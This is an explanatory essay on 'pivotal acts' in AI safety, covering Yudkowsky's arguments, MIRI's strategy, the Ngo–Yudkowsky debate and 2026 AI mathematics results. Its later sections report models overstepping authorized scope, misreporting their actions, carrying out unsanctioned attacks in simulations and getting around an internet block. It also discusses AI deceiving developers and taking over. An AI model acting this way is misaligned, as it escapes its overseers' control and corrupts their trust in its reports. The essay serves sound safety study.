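# Pivotal acts in AI safety: what they are, why they may need complex plans, and what a large capability lead buys

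## What a pivotal act is

A pivotal act is an action that decisively secures a good outcome from advanced artificial intelligence, or drastically raises the probability of one. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. He published it in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was drafting background reading for the field, but it caught on only after 2020, according to Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022). Most people who use the term worry that someone will eventually build an AI able to destroy humanity, and that a cautious developer can't protect against a careless one. A pivotal act would remove that danger, or most of it, for everyone.

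### The vocabulary of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Companies' definitions vary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders openly invoked AGI's arrival. Even if they were right, the system might not make a pivotal act possible. An act is pivotal because of its effect on the long-run odds, and a system could do most paid work without giving anyone a way to stop the next, more dangerous system.

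The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. In a fundraising post that also set out its strategy, MIRI (2017) reasoned backward from a good long-run future to the need to end this period. It argued that humanity would make terrible mistakes if it settled that future in a hurry, so it first needs a stable period in which to learn and deliberate. The stable period can't begin until someone ends the acute risk period, and the pivotal act is the step in this argument that does so. MIRI expected AGI to be the first technology that could make this possible. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its operators intend, without harmful side effects. MIRI expected every further capability to make alignment harder, so its goal was "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to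 end the acute risk period.

MIRI also wanted the project that took this step to be well ahead of its competitors. A lead is the calendar time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, and MIRI wanted a large one so that the project could spend some of that time on safety.

A decisive strategic advantage is different from a pivotal act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a capability gives that superiority depends on the surroundings, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination also requires more than the power to destroy, because a ruler has to stay safe from later attacks. An AI that wiped out both civilization and itself would never have dominated anything. Some pivotal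 acts would give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, such as a treatment that made many people far more intelligent. An AI that could shut down all rival laboratories against the wishes of the laboratories' owners comes much closer to having one.

### Yudkowsky's definition, and why he guards it

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This time span excludes most actions, since very little of what people rightly care about this year will matter by then. He also gives a more usable definition, in which a pivotal act upsets the gameboard by securing a win or drastically raising the probability of one.

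He calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that an author deliberately keeps narrow because he expects others to stretch it. GreaterWrong's *guarded definition* illustrates such stretching with Alice, a researcher who argues that shoppers are part of nature and select groceries, so a program in evolutionary biology should fund her study of supermarkets as research on natural selection. Her colleagues adopt a new term, "ecologically natural selection", so that they can keep discussing birds. If Alice then applies the new term to supermarkets too, she commits "an unusually strong discourtesy".

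The temptation Yudkowsky had in mind in AI was also about funding. Suppose a donor who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher can apply with a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles, which is far easier to write than a method for controlling a machine smarter than its makers. Asked how the paper relates to extinction, the researcher answers that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link may be true, but Yudkowsky objects that the paper would be only one small input into world economic growth, which has countless others. He calls this bait and switch, because the fear of extinction attracts money that then pays for something else.

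He makes the distinction more exact by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealer keeps turning cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the deal. It is therefore no comfort that consumers want voice assistants and have no use for a superintelligence, because companies will continue developing AI after they have released the voice assistants.

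A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues and could still end badly. Cards that raise the probability of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or make the dealer 1% slower, are not pivotal. A joker that permanently keeps every ace out of play is momentous, but Yudkowsky does not call it good, because people may or may not want a world with neither a red ace nor a black one.

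Yudkowsky grants that the one-point card is "highly desirable". With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so an act can be worth doing without being pivotal. There is also no cutoff between one point and eighty at which a card becomes pivotal. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need the category if researchers could put solid numbers on how much each project adds to the chance of success, but he thinks they can't, so he offers a qualitative test instead. The test makes sense only if the world is unlikely to find and play eighty one-point cards, which together would have the same effect as the single large one. Anyone who thinks the world can do that has much less reason to search for the large one.

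The examples on the Arbital page show roughly where he puts the boundary. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (an unsolved conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed) and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. After any of these, the same laboratories would still be building the same AI systems, and nobody would know any better how to control them.

Yudkowsky's examples include three levels of human intelligence enhancement. An expensive treatment that added five IQ points, and worked unreliably in people who were already very bright, would not be pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 would be borderline. Enhancement that made the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people would be pivotal, presumably because they might solve alignment where others had failed. The remaining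 candidates are tasks that a limited AI might perform, such as preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising (ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage), uploading human researchers and running them at high speed, or building nanotechnology that gave its operators a direct route to one of the other items.

A unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies is also borderline. Yudkowsky does not explain why, but it is probably because such a government could stop the deal only for as long as it lasted and its inspectors missed nothing. The classification matters because this is the item on his list that most resembles an international ban on dangerous AI.

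### The theorem-proving oracle

It is easy to build a safe AI if it doesn't have to do anything pivotal. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The difficulty is finding a safe system that can also do something pivotal. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* works through one attempt as a dialogue between Alice and Bob.

Alice proposes building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it would be safer than a "genie", an AI that acts in the world on its operators' orders. Bob replies that the oracle's safety depends on whether its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else, which is hard to specify. He adds that a genie with its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other AIs, at least for a while. If the oracle is 99.9% as hard to build as the genie, then choosing the oracle gives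 up that protection for almost no reduction in difficulty, which is a bad trade.

So Alice adds restrictions. She puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that it could manipulate the radio waves, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob then worries that it might manipulate the people who read its answers, so she hides the existence of people from it. Bob points out that it could deduce a lot from its own code, so she limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing. The best use she can think of for such a narrow channel is to ask which of two policies would better get humanity out of danger. Bob objects that a hostile machine would choose the policy that favored a hostile successor.

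Alice's final design is a box that outputs only proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, of theorems its operators have chosen in advance. A mechanical checker reads each proof and reports 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this design might work, but says it is now useless.

Alice objects that the box could settle the Riemann Hypothesis and advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that researchers at MIRI seldom know exactly which theorem they need. He says most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so having the box from the start would have put them perhaps a week or a month ahead. When Alice suggests that the box could propose theorems too, Bob answers that this would give it a rich channel for influencing the design of future AIs, which would make it dangerous again as well as useful.

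Yudkowsky concludes from this that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should state concretely how it would save the world, because the attempt tends to reveal that the plan is unsafe or accomplishes nothing. This rule is sound and takes little effort to follow. The dialogue is weaker evidence that every restricted AI must fail in one of these two ways, because Yudkowsky wrote both parts and his conclusion that the oracle is useless relies on the habits of one small research group. A commenter on the page observed that the oracle amounts to a very good SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Engineers already use such solvers to find faults in chips and software. Whether a vastly better one would change the odds by one point or by thirty is an empirical question. Yudkowsky himself writes that MIRI would make the oracle a high priority if somebody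 found a spectacularly clever use for it.

### A word with two meanings

Until November 2021 the term was even broader. "Pivotal" covered anything that decided humanity's future, for better or worse, so it included both human intelligence enhancement and a hostile AI taking over the universe. The question of how hard the easiest pivotal event would be could therefore get two very different answers, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. On November 16, one day after a long debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument takes place, a participant in the discussion edited the Arbital page with Yudkowsky's agreement. The edit limited "pivotal act" to events with good outcomes and renamed the bad ones "existential catastrophes". Older texts may use either meaning.

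A second ambiguity remains. In Arbital's broad sense, an act is pivotal if it drastically improves the odds by any route. Many people use the phrase only for stopping all rival AI projects, with "burn all GPUs" as the stock example. The mathematician Andrew Critch, in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, defines it as "a single, large world-changing act" and proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change together. Yudkowsky's definition does not contain the word "single".

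Neither sense includes the other. Intelligence enhancement could be pivotal even if every rival laboratory stayed open. Conversely, a company could close all its rivals and then make a ruinous choice itself, or hold them back for three years and waste the time. Raemon complained in 2022 that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. One reply in the discussion said that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that succeeds provided humanity survives for six years after AGI. Without such a plan, the delay isn't pivotal. Raemon added that people he raised this with in person seemed not to have known it.

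In one thread, confusion over the term led to a dispute about a post's title that did nothing to test the post's claim about time pressure. The post, published by Thomas Cederborg in October 2024 and listed under *Pivotal Acts* on LessWrong, was about how much time the world would gain if an AI closed down every rival project. He argued that even with every competitor gone, pressure inside the winning project could force a hasty decision about what goals to give its final AI. The original title said that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time, and a commenter objected that something that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. In the narrow sense of the term, the title made a surprising claim about the world, but this commenter read it as a contradiction. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's own example of the uploaded researchers counts as pivotal even though they might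 fail, so the commenter had misstated the definition they were defending. Cederborg changed the title, partly because the old one implied that the shutdown had been a good thing, which he had meant to leave open.

Some readers object to the Arbital page's efforts to guard the term's meaning. One stopped reading after a few paragraphs, arguing that an author can't make something rude by declaring it so. This reader also suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page reports were half a dozen people in MIRI's office. Another suggested that a term needing this much protection should have had a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit". That seems right, though it's too late to change the name. "Pivotal" and "act" are ordinary words, so people who hear the phrase in conversation assume they already know what it means.

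### Does the term favor heroics?

A commenter in the same discussion raised a more serious objection, that people should drop the term even when they use it correctly. The commenter argued that the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people to imagine heroic deeds, which rarely make complex systems safe. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defense that keep one failure from spreading. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but nobody would build a safety program around that. The commenter also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

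A defender of the term answered that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some major, deliberate action. The defender argued that "heroism rarely matters" is a rule of thumb that can't be used to recognize exceptions, and that the lack of precedents proves little because AGI is itself unprecedented. The defender also thought that people find vagueness comfortable because they don't have to face the downsides of a sequence of events that nobody has described.

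The critic replied that this misread the claim. He said that heroic acts can matter a great deal, but that most of the safety comes from elsewhere. In AI, he argued, some of it may come from ordinary incentives, since developers who want their products to work will want them aligned. Such forces could become strong enough without any event that seemed important at the time. He did not claim that this incentive would be enough.

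The argument depends largely on the defender's first premise, that AGI is catastrophic by default. Someone who doubts this has little reason to think a drastic remedy is necessary, and the nuclear plant is then a fair model. Even people who accept the premise can ask whether many smaller measures might add up to enough. Raemon said he was unsure about the whole framework, but he still held that a plan should explain how the world leaves the acute risk period, and that many plans that sound helpful don't, even when combined. That requirement applies equally to a slow process with a thousand contributors, and meeting it doesn't require anyone to be a hero.

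### Where people disagree

People who agree on the definition still disagree about how strong the act has to be. Yudkowsky holds that any AI able to perform one would be powerful enough to be dangerous. If he is right, alignment has to come first. Others think a milder act would be enough, or that people could carry it out with ordinary tools. They also disagree about how many steps the act takes, which matters because a plan whose steps depend on one another can fail at any of them. Finally, they disagree about where the time to align a powerful system, check it and use it would come from, since this could take months or years. That time would have to come from a leading developer far enough ahead to slow down, governments that agree to wait, or defenses good enough for the world to survive a rival's dangerous AI.

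## The case for one decisive act by an aligned AI

The argument for a pivotal act begins with competition among developers. Yudkowsky made it at length in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. The relevant part has six steps:

1. Rivals catch up with the leading developer within a few years.
2. A safe but weak AI does not stop them.
3. The leader must therefore do something very large with its AI, large enough that nobody else can go on to destroy the world.
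4. Anything that large takes a dangerous level of ability.
5. An AI with that ability could also use it to kill everyone, because developers can't separate the useful skill from the harmful one.
6. The developers must therefore align the AI, and they have to succeed on the first critical try, since a failure at that level leaves nobody to try again.

Yudkowsky sets a modest standard for alignment. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He is pessimistic because he thinks humanity has a deadline and only one try, either of which alone would be a grave threat by historical standards.

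### Why one careful developer isn't enough

Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In the essay, two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more can do so. He had given a similar window in September 2021, in the first of several conversations with Ngo that MIRI arranged. He said then that only a very few actors would have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years, and he called this the best case. Both figures are forecasts he did not calculate, so someone who expects a lead to last ten years can reject the argument at this step.

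An agreement among the large developers would, in his view, only postpone the deadline, because smaller and smaller groups would become able to build the dangerous system unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) compared AI with nuclear weapons, which a few great powers have largely kept to themselves. Yudkowsky granted that governments that controlled all the chips for training AGI might keep it locked up for seven years if it were as manageable as nuclear weapons. He doubted that it would be, because its owners would grow richer each time they made it more powerful, until it passed some point they couldn't identify in advance and killed everyone.

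A weak AI, however safe, would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory, the careless rival in Yudkowsky's examples, from destroying the world six months later. That is hard to dispute if the weak AI has to act alone, but less obvious if people use it to strengthen defenses or convince governments of the danger. The essay discusses such uses briefly, using the example of an AI that improves public debate by posting sound scientific arguments on Twitter.

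If weak systems aren't enough, somebody has to use a strong one to do something drastic. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power is required, which he thinks it mildly overstates. It would also be a poor choice for anyone who wanted to perform a pivotal act, because the AI would have to operate safely in the open world, with all its complications, and that makes it needlessly hard to align.

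He chose this example because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people will seriously discuss in politics. When someone is outraged, he can truthfully say he doesn't plan to do it. He still uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, by asking how they would apply to a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many fail because they apply only to systems that couldn't do anything so large.

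Yudkowsky told Ngo that he has another act in mind, which would be easier to align and just as unacceptable politically, but he didn't disclose it. This weakens the argument for everyone else, because the least demanding pivotal act determines the minimum ability an AI needs, and outsiders can't examine the act he considers least demanding.

Even if alignment were solved, someone would also have to authorize the act. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the owners of today's AI laboratories, or their governments, to knowingly go along with one. He says he doesn't know how to solve this problem, though it seems to him much less hopeless than alignment. Critch rejects the premise that the leader has to act alone, because he thinks many institutions could make the change together.

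### Is there a weak pivotal act?

The fourth step matters most, because the rest of the argument would be unnecessary if there were a weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says flatly that none exists, and gives three reasons.

If stopping every other AI project took only ordinary ability, a determined group could do it today without AGI. Since nobody can, the job must need an AI that finds solutions people are nowhere near finding, and its limits alone would not make such an AI safe.

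This argument doesn't show that only a dangerous mind can do what people can't. A pocket calculator does arithmetic that no person can match, and it is harmless. An AI might similarly outperform people because it is fast, cheap and runs in thousands of copies, while being unremarkable at everything that would make it a threat. Whether work of that kind could ever add up to a pivotal act is an empirical question, roughly the one Ngo raised.

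Yudkowsky's second reason is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. But only a small community has looked, and those who think of a promising candidate have reasons to keep quiet about it, as he does himself. The lack of published examples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The third reason concerns training. Developers make AI systems good at a task by letting them fail at it an enormous number of times, which works when failures are harmless and use few resources. Yudkowsky knows of no pivotal act that an AI could learn to perform entirely under such conditions. An AI couldn't practice shutting down the world's GPUs by failing a thousand times, for one thing because people would notice. So both the AI's skill and its good behavior have to carry over from a safe setting to a very different one. This is the best supported of the three reasons, since it describes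 how developers build these systems.

The fifth step is that ability is hard to confine. Yudkowsky argues, for example, that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. A developer can at most build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the properties that stop it from melting down.

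That leaves the first critical try, which is the first attempt to align an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if its alignment failed. Developers can learn from any number of mistakes with weaker systems, and Yudkowsky agrees that they will learn a lot. But he worries that some problems will appear only later, such as an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. He reasons that if this problem is about average in how early it appears, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it does. Nobody can check that fraction in advance. People who expect most failures to appear early, in a milder form, can accept the rest of the argument and still be fairly hopeful.

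### Choosing the act that is easiest to align

The argument implies that, among the acts that would end the acute risk period, the developer should choose the one for which an AI would be easiest to align, and build only the abilities that act requires.

The easiest act to align is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. An act with alarming physical effects might require less dangerous thinking than one that consists entirely of writing. For the same reason, an AI that looks for strategies in one field at a time is safer than one that searches every field it knows. The designers should therefore make broad searches rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission.

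Ngo's own candidate for a pivotal act, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can, does poorly under this rule. He thought it was relatively safe because the AI would solve intellectual problems instead of pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world. An AI doing alignment research would have to write code for other AIs and might have to model human psychology in great detail, and he considers both more dangerous than difficult physical engineering. He would rather use a less well-aligned AI for some other act first.

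The "minimal aligned AGI" that MIRI described in its 2017 strategy post follows the same rule. It would automate a fairly small set of concrete tasks in science and engineering. Its developers would need to know which parts of the system were working on which problems, and to account for all of its advanced reasoning. The project would also need tight security, secrecy about its research and a trustworthy command. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all these conditions.

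*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, corrects two misreadings of the post. The list of steps describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, but some readers took it for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. Bensinger also explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its abilities to a minimum. Some readers had misread "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as possible and then deploy.

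In the comments on the post, a reader asked about a developer who works hard on safety but can't fix a problem that will appear at some larger scale, and so runs the system well below that scale. Bensinger replied that a developer who has to rely heavily on this is probably in serious trouble. He said a good design should fail safely even if the AI turns out much smarter than anyone intended. He had more hope for a system that never searches for forbidden solutions than for one that searches but fails because its developers obstruct it.

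The largest AI companies are building broadly capable systems. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents a single model as the state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Customers pay for breadth, so companies have an incentive to build the opposite of the minimal system MIRI recommended. After making that recommendation, MIRI turned to advocating an international halt.

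### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's test for this narrow kind of alignment is to have an AI place two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level though not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. No existing technology can copy a strawberry this exactly, so the AI must be very capable. Making the strawberries as asked would show that its developers can direct it, and stopping afterward would show that it doesn't go on to reshape the world for purposes of its own.

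The test involves almost no human values, so an AI could pass it without knowing what makes a life go well. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a much more ambitious goal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Supporters of the narrow approach think the strawberry task is far easier than that and about as hard as a pivotal act. Once somebody has used an AI that passes the test to make the world safe from other AIs, people can take as long as they like to pursue the more ambitious goal.

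One critic described this as a plan to build an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone, and to decide afterward what to do with the power. He doubted that a handful of people could hold such power for long without misusing it, and preferred to work out the ambitious theory before AGI arrives. A defender answered that an AI with the ambitious goal would take just as much control, and that people would have had less time to think about where to steer. The defender also expected people to need decades of experience with working AGIs to get the ambitious version right. Neither could show which of these real dangers was larger.

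In the strawberry task, "do nothing else" also has no clear boundary, because the AI has to get atoms from somewhere and probably has to invent new equipment. Defenders suggest that people could put supplies in a room and ask the AI to leave the rest of the world alone. It is harder to answer the objection that training an AI to be good at long, difficult tasks may also give it general habits of pursuing goals. An AI with those habits won't naturally make one pair of strawberries and stop. Some goals may be much easier to instill than others, and this one could be among the hardest. If so, the strawberry task exaggerates how difficult useful alignment is.

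### Ngo's objection

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that people would find it very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI, but he doubted they would have to, because somewhat weaker AIs might do most of the work first. His doubt rests on a distinction between shallow and deep thinking. A shallow system applies a vast number of memorized patterns to problems that resemble its training data, while a deep one has general methods that also work on unfamiliar problems. Yudkowsky fears that those problems include how to get rid of its operators.

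In the September conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed several reasons to think that shallow systems could accomplish a lot. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do many reasoning tasks without pursuing goals of its own. Human brains evolved to compete for power and hardly at all to do science, so it should be easier to build an AI that is exceptional at science than one that is exceptional at conquest. Ngo also imagined an AI that could run experiments superbly for a few hours or days but would lose track of what it was doing over a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

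Yudkowsky liked the idea of a limited attention span but didn't trust it. He recalled a language model that trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. More generally, he thought Ngo was making a predictable mistake, because people who don't know how a skill works will imagine that it is more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also lead people to think skills are more connected than they are, and Yudkowsky agreed. For example, someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

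Yudkowsky conceded that if a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, were enough to save the world, he would try to build a shallow mind with an enormous memory and a deep search, and that this might well work. Science is harder, he said, because people have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually plan experiments. He said he could easily make a rock safe, but the AI also has to be capable enough to save the world. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be significantly less dangerous, but he knew of no pivotal act that needs only that.

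In his later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky wondered whether thousands of shallow thoughts a minute could substitute for one deep thought an hour. He couldn't rule it out, and he noted that in 2014 most people would have expected self-driving cars to arrive before a machine that mastered Go. Ngo then predicted in advance that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and remarked that machines had mastered Go but not mathematics.

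Yudkowsky drew the line at inventing nanotechnology, his standard example of deep work. An AI would have to discard old generalizations, find new ways to represent the problem and decide which questions to ask, all in a field where trial runs cost too much for ordinary training. He asked how an AI that could do this would fail to notice that the world contains people. Ngo said that walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's view more compelling, but he still expected people to find clever ways to get more out of narrow systems.

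Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, thought they disagreed about whether "deep generality" is a useful concept and whether it quickly takes AI from harmless to frightening. He thought they also disagreed about how easily politics and AI that isn't frightening could end the acute risk period.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics was the right place to test the prediction because a computer can check a proof. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro set a Tier 4 record by solving 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The previous best was 19%. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version of the tier. Days later, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated,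 according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

Those problems had known answers, but in August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had obtained results on ten open ones, including a proof that non-sofic groups exist, a central question in group theory. The computation for the solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, noted that two models already available to the public, one of them from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had since proved the result on non-sofic groups too. This is a small example of the quick catching-up that Yudkowsky's first step assumes, although a problem is easier to solve after someone has shown that an AI can solve it.

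In September, OpenAI released a result on one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Week's *Proof*, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, said that the proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution.

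OpenAI claimed three more results on October 26: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems), and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof on November 10, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

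Ngo was right that AI would succeed early in mathematics, but it doesn't yet surpass every mathematician the way the best machines beat every human Go player. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test because companies announce their successes but seldom their failures, so a success rate can't be calculated from the announcements. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown did say in August that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

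It is harder to tell whether the machines did it *shallowly*. The Week reports that 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a hundred years of continuous work, which looks a lot like the thousands of shallow thoughts that Yudkowsky imagined. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a program that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. This suggests that the proof needed a lot of hard work more than a new idea. The second half of the problem, the mass gap, has no similar program to build on, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. If an AI solved it soon, that would be much better evidence of deep thinking.

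But thousands of agents working in parallel aren't necessarily shallow, any more than a large university is. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed testing for shallowness by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it failed. New theorems are outside the data in one sense, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a proof may recombine known techniques to a degree that even experts find hard to judge. So Yudkowsky can say that any system able to do this much has become deep, and Ngo can say that the task turned out to be shallow, without either of them conceding much.

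The results do count against one version of Ngo's hope, in which an AI would understand mathematics better than people do and perhaps understand little else. The ability instead appeared in general-purpose systems that also write software and operate computers. This fits Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars, but companies chose to build general systems because they sell, which doesn't prove that an AI good only at mathematics is impossible. The abilities also don't improve entirely together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

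Ngo's broader expectation, that very useful systems would come before lethal ones, has held so far. Yudkowsky had allowed for a delay of less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and the point when someone could turn it into a system that destroys the world. None of the new theorems has made it harder to build such a system. In the Arbital dialogue, Bob told Alice that her theorem-proving box would be safe and useless, and nothing in the first months with something like that box has proved him wrong. But it has only been months, and mathematicians have barely begun to work out what the results imply.

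### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task its user had authorized without checking back first. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and OpenAI found more such deception than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", the tendency to stop before a difficult task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

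The strawberry task isolates this difficulty. GPT-6.1 had become better at completing tasks but worse at doing nothing beyond them. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a useful ability brings a dangerous one with it, because the persistence that gets an agent past a software error can also get it past a restriction. Still, this was one model, OpenAI had not yet found the cause, and the company has released few details of the tests. Nothing in the reports indicates that the model had hostile aims or was anywhere near capable enough for a failure to kill everyone.

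The case also shows trial and error working as it should. OpenAI tested the model, disliked the result and kept it from the public. People who think developers will get many chances to correct their mistakes can fairly cite this. Yudkowsky would answer that these chances come before the critical try, and that using them well helps only if the tests predict how a much stronger system will behave.

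The record of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is discouraging on that point. OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on a new internal test, against 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in its own simulations, where Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra identified an action as out of scope in its reasoning and took it anyway. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off and that the model may have recognized the simulation. Even so, the two tests disagreed about which model was more likely to overstep, and a developer about to make a critical try would need to know which test to believe.

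OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model and correct the behavior through further training that rewards staying within limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the cancellation. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems and had cut them off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had paused that training after a different model got around a block on internet access. In Bensinger's terms, cutting off internet access puts an obstacle in the AI's way but doesn't make the AI stop looking for a way around it.

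InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model is also OpenAI's first public one rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. Its release shows that OpenAI was satisfied with the repair, but an outside test would be stronger evidence that the repair worked. In a 2017 post, MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align if their developers left the problem until after they had built the system. If that is true of an AI strong enough for a pivotal act, seven weeks will be far too short, and the developer will need a lead of years over its rivals.

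## The case for building a large lead and spending it on safety

When a company stops to repair a dangerous model, a less careful rival may overtake it. If the repair takes years, as MIRI expected, the company has to start far ahead to keep its lead. Some people conclude that a careful developer, or a group of trustworthy countries, should get well ahead of everyone else. It could later use its lead to slow down, do safety research, protect its systems from theft and negotiate from strength. People who hold this view don't have to name a pivotal act in advance, because they expect a large lead to leave several options open.

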